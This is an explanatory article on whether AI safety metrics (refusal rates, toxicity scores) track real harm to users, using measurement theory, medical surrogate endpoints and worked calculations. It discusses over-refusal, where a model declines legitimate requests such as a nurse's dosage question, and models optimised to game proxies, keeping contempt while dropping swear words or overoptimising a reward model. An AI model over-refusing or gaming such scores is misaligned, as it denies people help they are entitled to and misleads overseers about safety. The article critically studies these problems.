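# Do refusal rates and toxicity scores track harm to users?

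## What refusal rates and toxicity scores measure, and what they stand for

AI companies and outside testers use refusal rates and toxicity scores to describe the safety of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The refusal rate is the share of test requests, usually for something dangerous, that the model declines to answer. The toxicity score is a number that a separate program, called a classifier, gives to a piece of text, often as an estimate of how likely a reader is to find it toxic. Both numbers are proxies, which people measure because the thing they care about (the target) is hard to measure. The target here is harm to people, and neither number counts people who were harmed.

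Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, warn against assuming too quickly that a better score means less harm. If a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, they argue, users' exposure to harm has not necessarily halved, because the scale is typically unvalidated and its relation to real-world outcomes is unknown. They contrast this with temperature, whose scale has physical anchors such as the freezing point of water. Even on a scale with anchors, halving the number may not halve the quantity. For example, 10°C is not half as warm as 20°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention.

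### How testers produce the numbers

To measure a refusal rate, a tester sends a fixed set of prompts to the model, usually once each. The tester then classifies each answer as a refusal or not, often using a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. The rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of prompts.

In a hypothetical test of 200 harmful prompts, the judge model marks 170 answers as refusals, so the refusal rate is 85%. Of the other 30 answers, 12 are harmless. For example, when asked how to get into an ex-partner's flat, the model explained how to recover belongings through the courts. The remaining 18 give the help that the prompt asked for, so the failure rate, the share of harmful requests that get a violating answer, is 9%. Counting every non-refusal as a failure would give 15%. The difference matters because developers now train models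 to give harmless answers like these 12. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports improvement in both "safely completing unsafe requests" and avoiding unnecessary refusals.

Some testers publish failure rates directly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Readers might conclude from these rates that Gemini 4 Neon is four times as dangerous as GPT-6.2 Astra.

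To produce a toxicity score, a company asks people to label a large number of comments as toxic or not, then trains a classifier to predict the labels. The classifier returns a number between 0 and 1 for any text. For years the standard tool was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

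To test a language model this way, a tester has the model write a number of texts and averages their scores. Here is an invented case with four texts and two possible new versions of the model, both of which reproduce the fall from 0.48 to 0.23:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| New version A | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
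| New version B | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

If the tester counts every text scoring above 0.5 as toxic, version A reduces the number of toxic texts from two to none and version B reduces it from two to one, even though both versions have the same mean score. If nine in ten users send the prompt that text 1 answers, version B spares at most one user in ten from a toxic text.

Halving the average Perspective score does not necessarily halve the share of readings in which someone finds the text toxic. It would if each score were the true probability that a reader finds the text toxic, and if the test texts resembled the ones people get. But *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scores do not correspond to how common toxicity is, how severe it is, or how much raters agreed. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of texts of which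 half were toxic.

Suppose the scores are exactly right for a set of texts of which half are toxic, but only 2 in 100 of a chatbot's real answers are toxic. By Bayes' rule, an answer that scores 0.48 then has about a 1.8% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.23 has about a 0.6% chance. The score has halved, but the probability has fallen to a third. A halved score can therefore go with a drop of more than half in the probability of toxicity, and nobody can tell from the score alone how large the drop is.

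### Which harm each number stands for

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write product standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the probability depends partly on people's exposure to the hazard and their chances of avoiding or limiting the damage. In these terms, a violating answer from a chatbot is a hazard, and a failure rate is a count of hazards under test conditions. For chatbots, the definition of harm should probably be slightly broader, since most people would include distress and humiliation even where a doctor would find no injury.

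"User harm" covers three different things. One is harm to the person in the conversation, such as when the chatbot insults them, gives them a wrong dose or encourages them in a plan to hurt themselves. The toxicity score comes closest to measuring this, though Perspective's makers intended it for comment sections, where it could give feedback to commenters and help moderators or readers sort through comments. Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 papers by their use of the tool and found 61 that used it to evaluate language models. The score can miss harm to the user, because a wrong dose in polite prose gets a low toxicity score.

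A user can also harm other people with the model's help, for example through fraud or an attack. Refusal rates on dangerous requests relate to this kind of harm, which depends on uplift, the increase in what a person can do with the model beyond what other available tools allow. Refusing instructions that anyone can find with a search engine raises the refusal rate but probably prevents very little harm.

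A model can also harm users by refusing legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal. For example, a nurse might ask about a lethal dose in order to avoid giving one, and the model might decline to answer. A refusal rate on harmful prompts does not measure over-refusal, so a model that refused everything would get the best score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) cites this problem to explain why its new safety index also credits answers to harmless requests. Developers now report both kinds of result too. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as keeping high rates of harmless responses to harmful single-turn requests, with among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

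Refusal rates, toxicity scores and harm to users can move separately, even within one model. For Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal alongside some regressions in how the model responded to users talking about suicide and self-harm. Changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic's claude.ai app gives the model, largely fixed these regressions. The same model could therefore behave worse in another company's product, which has its own system prompt.

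### From safety as an idea to harm

There are several steps between the concept of "safety" and actual injury to a person, and a score is one of the steps in the middle. The table shows each step for an invented test on self-harm.

| Link | In the invented test | How the link can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Idea to scenario | "Safe" becomes "gives no help with self-harm" | Testers omit harms they did not think of, or disagree about what is harmful |
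| Scenario to prompt | 50 blunt requests for methods | Real users hint, role-play, or reach the subject after twenty messages |
| Prompt to output | The bare model answers each prompt once | The product adds instructions and filters, and a second try may get another answer |
| Output to score | A judge model marks 46 answers as refusals and 4 as failures | The judge errs, or gives a curt refusal the same mark as a kind one with a helpline number |
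| Score to exposure | A failure rate of 8% | Nobody knows how many people send such requests |
| Exposure to harm | Someone reads a violating answer | The reader may ignore it, know it already, or act on it |

Yu and colleagues call the first part of this chain a proxy of a proxy because testers turn an abstract idea of safety into scenarios or prompts, then reduce these to outputs and numbers.

Toxicity scores depend on raters' labels, and raters disagree. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments in the dataset. A single score for a text averages over people whom the text affects differently.

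Exposure is the number of times people encounter harmful output over a stated period. Social media companies had to consider it before AI companies did. Facebook (2019) argued that content does harm by being seen and that views are very uneven, since one post may go viral while another stays online for years unread. The company, now called Meta, therefore estimates what share of all views on Facebook and Instagram are of content that breaks its rules. It calls this share prevalence. A prevalence of 0.2% over a billion views amounts to two million encounters. For chatbots, prevalence means how often a kind of request or answer occurs in real use. A chatbot's answer is normally read only by the person who asked, so exposure depends on how often people send the requests on which the model fails. Yu and colleagues make a rough estimate of exposure by multiplying failure rates by the prevalence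 of each kind of request.

Meta also states that its measure assumes the impact of violating content is proportional to its views. This is a strong assumption about the last link, from exposure to harm, because the same sentence about suicide can affect a reader at risk of suicide differently from one who is drafting it for a novel.

Some faults in the chain don't distort comparisons between models or versions. If a judge model misses one in five violating answers from every model and version, the measured failure rate is always 80% of the true one, so the ranking stays the same and a halved measurement still means a halved failure rate. Uneven faults are the ones to worry about, such as a judge that misses a larger share of one model's violating answers than another's, or a new version that improves on blunt requests but not on hints.

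### What 210 benchmarks measure

A review by Yu and colleagues gives evidence on how often safety tests leave these links unexamined. They searched machine learning, language processing and AI ethics venues, along with preprints, for papers that introduce a safety benchmark, meaning a fixed test with a scoring rule. They defined safety broadly, so the collection includes tests of bias, privacy and robustness as well as refusal. They classified 210 benchmarks by hand, with one author coding each benchmark and another checking it.

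Of these, 170 (81%) test only risks that the designers had defined in advance, and just 2 set out to find wholly unforeseen ones. In 166 (79%), the main or only result is the share of passes or failures. In 143 (68%), each test is a single message and reply, whereas a person in distress or a patient fraudster would exchange many messages with a chatbot. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of severity, 14 of them with a principled justification. Those that make no such distinction can count a rude joke and a working plan for an attack as one failure each.

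Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative trends, which seems right because they did not draw a random sample. They added benchmarks until new batches stopped showing new patterns, at about 160, and continued to 210 to make sure. The argument would be much the same if the true figure for pass/fail scoring were 70% rather than 79%. A bigger limitation is that the counts describe how people design tests and include no data on harm. A single-turn, pass/fail test could still track harm closely if most harm came from single-turn requests and the failures were about equally bad.

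The proxies also have practical advantages. They are cheap to use. Perspective, for example, was free for researchers, returned a score in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. Results are repeatable as long as the tester keeps the prompts, the judge and the model version fixed. Researchers can run the same test on dozens of models in the same week, which no study of real users could match, and a refusal test can produce a result without anyone being hurt. A developer needs some number before release, when there are no users to observe, and for a risk like help with biological weapons, waiting for data on actual harm would be a terrible policy.

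### Three claims about the link to harm

Someone who says that a model with a better safety score does less harm may have any of three claims in mind. From weak to strong:

1. The proxy ranks systems correctly. Of two models, the one with the better score does less harm.
2. Improving the proxy never raises harm. This is a monotonic relation, and it leaves open how much harm falls, or whether it falls at all.
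3. Halving the proxy halves harm. This is a proportional relation. For refusals the number to halve is the failure rate, since a better refusal rate is a higher one.

Different decisions require different relationships between scores and harm. A company choosing between two chatbots only needs the scores to rank them correctly. A developer deciding whether to ship an update needs to know that the better score doesn't come with a loss elsewhere. Anyone estimating how many people a safety measure protected needs the score to be roughly proportional to harm. Any such claim should also specify whether "harm" means harm per conversation or in total. A model with half another's failure rate and ten times its users produces five times as many violating answers if the users send the same mix of requests.

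A safety test can't be assumed even to rank models correctly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests of supposedly the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. This is a question of construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Two conflicting rankings can't both be right about the same harm, but Desai and colleagues allow that each could be right about a different one. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) finds that the total score on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, does not isolate a single tendency to refuse, though it notes that such a score can still rank overall safety.

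A proxy that ranks existing models correctly may still fail to predict how a change to a model will affect the target. Using a proxy for that kind of prediction means treating it as a surrogate. Even if models with low toxicity scores today are gentler with their users, a developer could lower a score by training a model to drop its swear words but keep the contempt, which would hurt people about as much as before. A developer could also raise a refusal rate by having the model decline any question that mentions a drug, which would leave a nurse without an answer.

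## Theory: when an improvement in a proxy implies an improvement in its target

A halved score can mean halved harm only if the score is on a ratio scale, such as length or a count of people, where equal differences stand for equal amounts and zero means "none". An interval scale, such as Celsius, also has equal differences, but its zero is a convention, so "half as much" doesn't make sense on it. It doesn't make sense on an ordinal scale either, such as the places in a race, because only the order of the numbers carries information.

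### What "half as toxic" requires

Suppose a toxicity score is ordinal, meaning that it only ranks texts from less to more toxic. Every score can then be replaced with its square or square root, because the order of the texts stays the same. If a text's score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, the drop is 52% on the original scale, 77% with squared scores, and 31% with square roots. An ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer any one of these percentages.

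The average of an ordinal score may fail even to rank two versions of a model, because squaring the scores keeps the texts in the same order but can reverse the order of the averages. If one version writes two texts that score 0.5 each, and another writes two that score 0.1 and 0.8, the second has the lower mean (0.45 against 0.50). After squaring, it has the higher mean (0.325 against 0.25).

A score that gives the true probability that a reader would call the text toxic is better. Zero means that no reader would, and twice as many readers would at 0.4 as at 0.2. This makes the score a ratio scale for readers' verdicts, but not for harm. Suppose 40% of readers call one text toxic because it swears at a football team, and 20% call another toxic because it tells people like them that they should not exist. The second text has half the score but probably does more harm. The ratio would carry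 over to harm only if the average harm per toxic verdict were the same for every text, and texts that nobody calls toxic did no harm.

A failure rate is a ratio scale for violating answers in the test, so half the rate means half as many violating answers. It may not be a ratio scale for harm, especially when some harm arises in ways the test doesn't cover. Suppose a chatbot contributes to 100 injuries a year, 60 through the kind of answer in the test and 40 through other kinds. Halving the first group cuts the total by 30%, to 70, and a perfect test result would still leave 40 injuries.

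False alarms by a judge model also give a model that never fails a measured failure rate above zero. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violating answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It will report a failure rate of 13.5% when the true rate is 10%, and 9.25% when the true rate is 5%. The true rate has halved, but the measured rate has dropped by less than a third. With false alarms, differences between measured rates are still meaningful, but ratios are not.

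### Surrogate endpoints and the heart-rhythm trial

Even a score on a perfect scale may not predict how a developer's change to the model will affect people. Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. A trial that waits for patients to die or go blind is slow and expensive, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, something that changes sooner, such as cholesterol or the size of a tumour. Fleming and DeMets (1996) explain in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that the treatment's effect on the surrogate has to predict its effect on the patient's health, which is a much stronger requirement than a correlation between the surrogate and health.

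A classic example is ventricular arrhythmia, irregular heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. It is associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications. Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed the irregular beats well, and the US regulator approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmia. More than 200,000 people a year eventually took them in the United States, although nobody had run a trial to test whether they reduced deaths.

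The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) did so in people who had survived a heart attack. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how the investigators first gave patients the drugs and checked recordings of their heartbeats. They randomised only the 1,727 patients (75% of those recruited) whose arrhythmia one of the drugs had suppressed, so the proxy had already improved in everyone who entered the comparison. Over an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%), a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

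Fleming and DeMets list four ways in which a surrogate can fail, and each has a plausible counterpart in chatbots:

- The surrogate may accompany the disease without being on the path that leads to the bad outcome. Swear words may accompany cruel answers in this way, while the cruelty does the damage.
- The treatment may affect only one of several paths to the outcome. A model may learn to refuse blunt requests for suicide methods and still encourage a user's despair over a long conversation.
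- The treatment may work through a path that the surrogate misses. If a developer adds a helpline number to every refusal, fewer people may come to harm while the refusal rate stays the same.
- The treatment may have effects of its own that have nothing to do with the disease. Training a model to refuse more could make it curt with users in distress.

They consider the last of these the most important, though they admit that they can only speculate about why particular surrogates failed.

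The record for cholesterol is more mixed. Across 50 randomised trials of diets and drugs, treatment lowered cholesterol by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. But deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. A later trial of one drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. So a drop in cholesterol can predict lower mortality for one treatment but not for others. Fleming and DeMets were collecting failures, so their review can't be used to estimate how often surrogates fail. It does show that a proxy that worked for one kind of change needs new evidence for another kind.

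### Why correlation does not settle the matter

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition: a surrogate should give a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint at all. In practice, the treatment must change the surrogate, the surrogate must be associated with the outcome, and the surrogate must capture the whole effect of the treatment. If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, the last requirement is P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S). Once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help us predict the outcome any better. For a chatbot, two answers with the same score would have to do the same harm on average, whichever version of the model wrote them.

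If this holds and expected harm is a linear function of the score, a + bS, then lowering the average score by d lowers expected harm by bd. Halving the average score halves expected harm only if a is zero, so the question about the scale remains even for a surrogate that meets Prentice's requirement.

Checking that a surrogate correlates with an outcome is easier than checking that it captures a treatment's whole effect on that outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice, and researchers have often relied on correlation instead. Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, found that a surrogate can still lead to the wrong conclusion even when it is perfectly correlated with the outcome within each group of patients.

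An invented example with toxicity scores shows why. Readers rate their distress from 0 to 10. With the old version of a model, the rating is always ten times the toxicity score. The new version has learned to express contempt without swearing, so the rating is always 3 points higher than ten times the score. Scores and ratings correlate perfectly within each version, but the average score falls from 0.48 with the old version to 0.23 with the new one, while average distress rises from 4.8 to 5.3.

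Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and the surrogate has a good effect on the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that satisfy several published formal definitions.

Even when a surrogate causes the outcome and doesn't merely accompany it, knowing the direction of its average causal effect isn't enough to rule out the paradox, according to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016). For example, refusals on a certain topic might prevent harm on average because a few of the requests are very dangerous. An update that adds refusals only for nurses and worried parents would still leave people worse off.

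Analysts often look for a proxy by fitting the outcome to whatever measurements they have. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that this gives biased answers when something else drives both the proxy and the outcome. For example, a careful company may have a high refusal rate and also check users' ages and follow up complaints. If its users come to less harm mostly because of those other measures, a competitor that copied only the refusals would prevent little harm.

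A trial also can't observe the same patient both with and without the treatment, so we can't fully know how effects on the surrogate and on the outcome are related in individual people. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) handles this by assuming the worst case that fits the data. Its estimate of a surrogate's usefulness shrinks towards zero when the data are consistent with the surrogate and the outcome moving in opposite directions. Chatbot testers have a slight advantage over doctors because they can send the same prompt to both versions of a model, but they still can't see how a user would have reacted to the answer that the user didn't get.

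### Ten thousand requests

A refusal rate can change greatly without any effect on misuse. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests on a sensitive topic are malicious. System A refuses 60 of the malicious requests and nothing else, so its refusal rate is 0.6%. System B refuses the same 60 and 4,950 legitimate requests, so its rate is 50.1%. System C refuses 90 malicious requests and 10 legitimate ones, so its rate is 1%.

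| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests refused, of 100 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Legitimate requests refused, of 9,900 | 0 | 4,950 | 10 |
| Refusal rate over all requests | 0.6% | 50.1% | 1.0% |
| Malicious requests answered | 40 | 40 | 10 |

Going from A to B raises the refusal rate by 49.5 percentage points and prevents no misuse, while going from A to C raises it by 0.4 points and prevents three-quarters of the misuse that A allowed. Someone who saw only the refusal rates would choose B.

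If harm means only misuse, the move from A to B is consistent with a monotonic relation, since the proxy improves and harm stays the same. It is not consistent if harm also includes what happens to the 4,950 people who didn't get an answer. If one in a thousand of them went on to make a dangerous mistake, about five people would be harmed and nobody would be protected.

On a test of only malicious prompts, A and B would each score 60% and C would score 90%, so the test would show C's advantage but not B's over-refusal. B is an extreme case, but a refusal rate over mixed requests has the same defect when the numbers are smaller.

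### Learning from past changes

If neither correlation nor a causal story is enough, developers can check whether earlier product changes that improved the proxy also improved the target. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, explains how to do this and when a team can release a change based on an offline test, or eval, without an A/B test that gives the new version to a random part of the users. The answer depends on separating four claims that people make when they call an eval valid.

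| Level | What has to agree | An example for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The judge's verdict and a person's verdict on single answers | Both call the same answers harmful |
| Cross-system | Two rankings of different models | The benchmark and human raters put the same model first |
| Unit | The score and the outcome for the same user within one trial | Users who got better-scoring answers came to less harm |
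| Trial | The effects of many changes on the score and on the outcome | Updates that improved the score more also reduced harm more |

Developers usually validate their evals at the first two levels, but the decision to release a change depends on their validity at the trial level. Schultzberg proves that an eval can be valid at the unit level without being valid at the trial level, and vice versa.

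Two invented cases show that Prentice's requirement is neither sufficient nor necessary for a score to predict how an update will affect users. In the first, each update affects users only through the score, so the requirement holds within every A/B test. But all updates raise the score by the same amount, and the higher score helps users in half of the updates and hurts them in the other half. A rise in the score therefore doesn't predict whether the next update will help or hurt users. In the second case, the score is the share of good answers, and every update raises it and the share of satisfied users by the same number of points. But the satisfied users are no more likely than others to have received the good answers, so Prentice's requirement fails in every test even though the score predicts the effect of every update perfectly.

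#### Noise and biased judges

R² measures how strongly the two effects are related across changes. It is the share of the variation in outcome effects that a straight line through the score effects accounts for. Teams tend to underestimate it because they estimate both effects from finite samples, which adds noise. In Schultzberg's example, true effects on the eval have a variance of 4 across changes and measurement noise adds 1, so the measured effects have a reliability of 4/5, or 0.8. For the outcome, the true variance and the noise are equal, so the reliability is 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 would then be measured as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a team that found 0.24 might abandon a fairly good proxy. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known noise from the variances before calculating R².

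For serious harm, the noise would be much worse. If one conversation in 100,000 leads to serious harm, an A/B test with a million conversations per version should produce about ten cases with the old version and five with an update that halves the risk. The difference between the two counts typically varies by about four by chance, so one experiment could easily miss the improvement.

More data will not remove the error if the judge is not equally accurate on both versions. In Schultzberg's example, a judge passes 90% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones. An update raises the true share of good answers from 63% to 65%. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, the measured share rises from 58.55% to 60.25%, a gain of 1.7 points instead of 2, but in the right direction. If the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good answers, perhaps because of their style, the new version's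 measured share is 58.3%, a quarter of a point lower than the old version's. A larger test would only make the team more confident in this wrong result. To correct it, people have to label a sample of answers from both versions.

This could easily happen in safety tests. A judge trained on flat refusals may be less accurate on a newer model's long, partly helpful replies, and that error matters most when comparing the old and new versions.

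#### Mixing different kinds of change

Pooling different kinds of changes can also create a correlation between score and outcome that is absent within each kind. Schultzberg constructs two classes of change, each with an R² of zero. One has low average effects on both the score and the outcome, and the other has high average effects on both. Pooling them gives an R² of 0.81. This risk is greatest in comparisons across very different models. Newer models might score better on safety tests and also do less harm because their makers improved many things at once, even if the score can't predict how the next small update to any of them would affect harm.

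Schultzberg demonstrated this on real data from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of randomised headline tests from a US media site. After exclusions, the analysis covered 183 headline changes. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, but R² was only 0.023 even after the correction for noise. To release a headline without an A/B test while keeping the risk of no benefit at 10%, the team would have needed the rating to rise by 134 points, when the largest possible rise is 100.

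This result is weak evidence about safety scores. A vague headline can get more clicks than a clear one because it withholds the point. Schultzberg deliberately chose this mismatch between clarity and clicks to show that measuring a proxy precisely doesn't make it predictive. The outcomes in the framework are also product metrics, such as engagement, revenue or resolved support tickets, rather than harm, and a change can raise engagement while making things worse for some users. The method would work with harm as the outcome, but a developer would first need a record of many comparable updates with measured effects on harm.

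Even a proven relation between a proxy and its target can stop holding. Once a team releases high-scoring changes without A/B tests, it no longer collects outcome data on them, so it can't notice if they stop helping. Schultzberg recommends testing a random fraction of these changes anyway.

### What happens when developers optimise a proxy

A score can stop tracking what it is meant to measure once people start working to improve it. Goodhart's law, which originated in economic policy, holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys 373 studies of language model evaluation and safety with this problem in mind, using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's division of the law into four types.

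The regressional type comes from selection alone. A developer who tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the best safety score has partly selected for luck. If half the variance in the scores is noise, about half of the winner's lead over the average will disappear in a fresh test. In the extremal type, a relation that held in the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. Introducing some refusals may prevent harm, but going from many refusals to nearly all mostly affects legitimate users. The causal type arises when someone changes the proxy without changing what made it informative, as with the model that stops swearing but still writes contemptuous replies. In the adversarial type, someone with other aims exploits the proxy, as when a fraudster learns which phrasings the filter lets through.

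Ulurmak and Kurban caution that you can't tell the type of failure from its symptom. A score that improves while harm stays level could result from any of the four types, and the remedies differ. A fresh test corrects for choosing a model because of a lucky score, but it doesn't help a toxicity score detect contempt expressed in polite words.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of increasingly optimising a language model against a proxy. Developers commonly train language models against a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Asking people about every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against the proxies. As optimisation increased,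 the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

They described the curves with a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model has moved from the original. One method they tried was best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is chosen. With this method, the gold reward followed d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β), where α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the gain to 0.75, even though the chosen answers have higher proxy scores. Larger proxy models and more training data made the decline smaller.

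The experiment is from 2022 and its target was another model, so the exact curves shouldn't be assumed to hold for current systems or for harm. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) later removed most of the decline in its tests by combining several reward models and discounting answers on which they disagreed. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that such ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because the reward models tend to share errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) showed that similar declines occur in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

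A better safety score is weaker evidence of reduced harm if the developer trained the model against whatever produces the score. A developer who trains a model to satisfy a toxicity classifier, and then reports that classifier's scores, is measuring only the proxy. A different classifier would be a better check, though not a fully independent one if both learned from similar labels. Judgements by people who had no part in the training would be better still.

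### When a monotonic reading is justified

Statisticians have worked out conditions that exclude the surrogate paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a set of three, which it credits to work by Parast and colleagues from 2024. For a chatbot, let a higher score mean a safer answer. The conditions then become:

1. Users who get higher-scoring answers fare better, whichever version wrote them.
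2. At every possible cut-off, the new version has at least as large a share of answers above it as the old version.
3. Among answers with the same score, users of the new version fare no worse than users of the old one.

These conditions are enough because the change from the old version to the new one can be split into two steps. The first step changes the mix of scores to that of the new version but keeps the results for users at each score the same. By the first two conditions, this leaves users no worse off on average. The second step changes the results at each score to those of the new version, which by the third condition again leaves users no worse off on average.

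A better average is not enough to meet the second condition. Suppose the old version writes 100 texts with a toxicity score of 0.30 each, and the new version writes 90 at 0.10 and 10 at 0.90. The average improves from 0.30 to 0.18, but the new version has ten very toxic texts where the old one had none. If most of the harm comes from very toxic texts, harm has gone up. The scores alone are enough to check this condition if testers publish the whole distribution.

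For refusals, the first condition generally holds among malicious requests and fails among legitimate ones, where a refusal leaves the user worse off. A developer therefore has to measure the two groups separately and require that the refusal rate doesn't fall for malicious requests or rise for legitimate ones. The test requests also need to resemble the ones people send, or the conditions may hold in the test but not in the product.

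The third condition is the hardest. It failed in CAST, where patients on the drugs died more often even though the drugs had suppressed their arrhythmia. Checking it directly requires data on how users of the new version fare, which the proxy was supposed to replace. Before release, a developer can only argue for it, either from a record of similar changes, as Schultzberg proposes, or from how the change works. Arguing from how the change works is sometimes good enough. If a developer adds a filter that replaces instructions for suicide with a kind message and a helpline number, and leaves every other answer as it was, there are few ways for the change to hurt anyone. Retraining the whole model to get the same improvement in the score could alter its tone, its advice and its behaviour in long conversations, and those changes would not show up in the score.

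## Calculations: from a failure rate to the number of people exposed

To estimate how many people a model's failures reach, a developer has to multiply the failure rate by numbers that safety tests don't measure, such as how often people send each kind of request. Those numbers are hard to find, and it is hard to know which stay the same when the failure rate falls.

### The formula

A hypothetical chatbot receives 100 million requests a month, of which 0.2%, or 200,000, ask for help writing scam messages. With a failure rate of 10%, it writes 20,000 such messages. If one in twenty of these is used to cheat somebody, there are 1,000 victims, and at an average loss of $500 they lose $500,000. If 60% of this loss would have happened anyway, because the fraudsters could have copied a template from the internet, the chatbot added $200,000 of harm.

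Repeating this for every kind of request and adding up the results gives the expected harm:

H = Σ N × q × f × u × s × (1 − c)

N is the total number of requests. The other quantities vary by kind of request: q is the prevalence, f the failure rate, u the chance that someone uses the answer harmfully, s the average severity when they do, and c the share of the harm that would have happened without the model. The exposure is N × q × f. Adding up different kinds of harm requires a common unit of severity, such as money or years of healthy life, and people will disagree about how to convert one harm into another.

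If f halves for every kind of request and everything else stays the same, including the severity of the remaining failures, H halves. Suppose an update stops the chatbot from writing the clumsier half of its scam messages, which never fooled anyone. The failure rate halves, but all 1,000 victims still lose their money.

Refusal rates make large changes in f look small. If every non-refusal counts as a failure, going from 98% to 99% refusals halves the failures, just as going from 80% to 90% does. But the smaller the failure rate, the more prompts a tester needs to measure such a change.

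### Weighting failures by what people ask for

Yu and colleagues calculate the exposure per message, which they call a calibrated frequency:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They take refusal rates from Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-BENCH 2024*, a test with 5,694 prompts on 314 kinds of risk drawn from government regulations and company policies. The prevalences come from Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, who gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. OpenAI's moderation tool sorted the messages into categories. For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the results are:

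| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency | Per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 69 |
| Violence | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1.15 × 10⁻² | 11,500 |

These are the figures in the paper's appendix. A table in its main text swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content.

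The model's failure rate on sexual content is about 1.3 times its failure rate on violence, but the calibrated frequency is nearly ten times as high. Compared with self-harm, sexual content has a failure rate about nine times as high and a calibrated frequency about a thousand times as high. The calculation leaves out severity, so these figures don't make sexual content the bigger problem. One set of self-harm instructions given to somebody at risk of suicide could easily do more harm than a thousand explicit stories that adults asked for.

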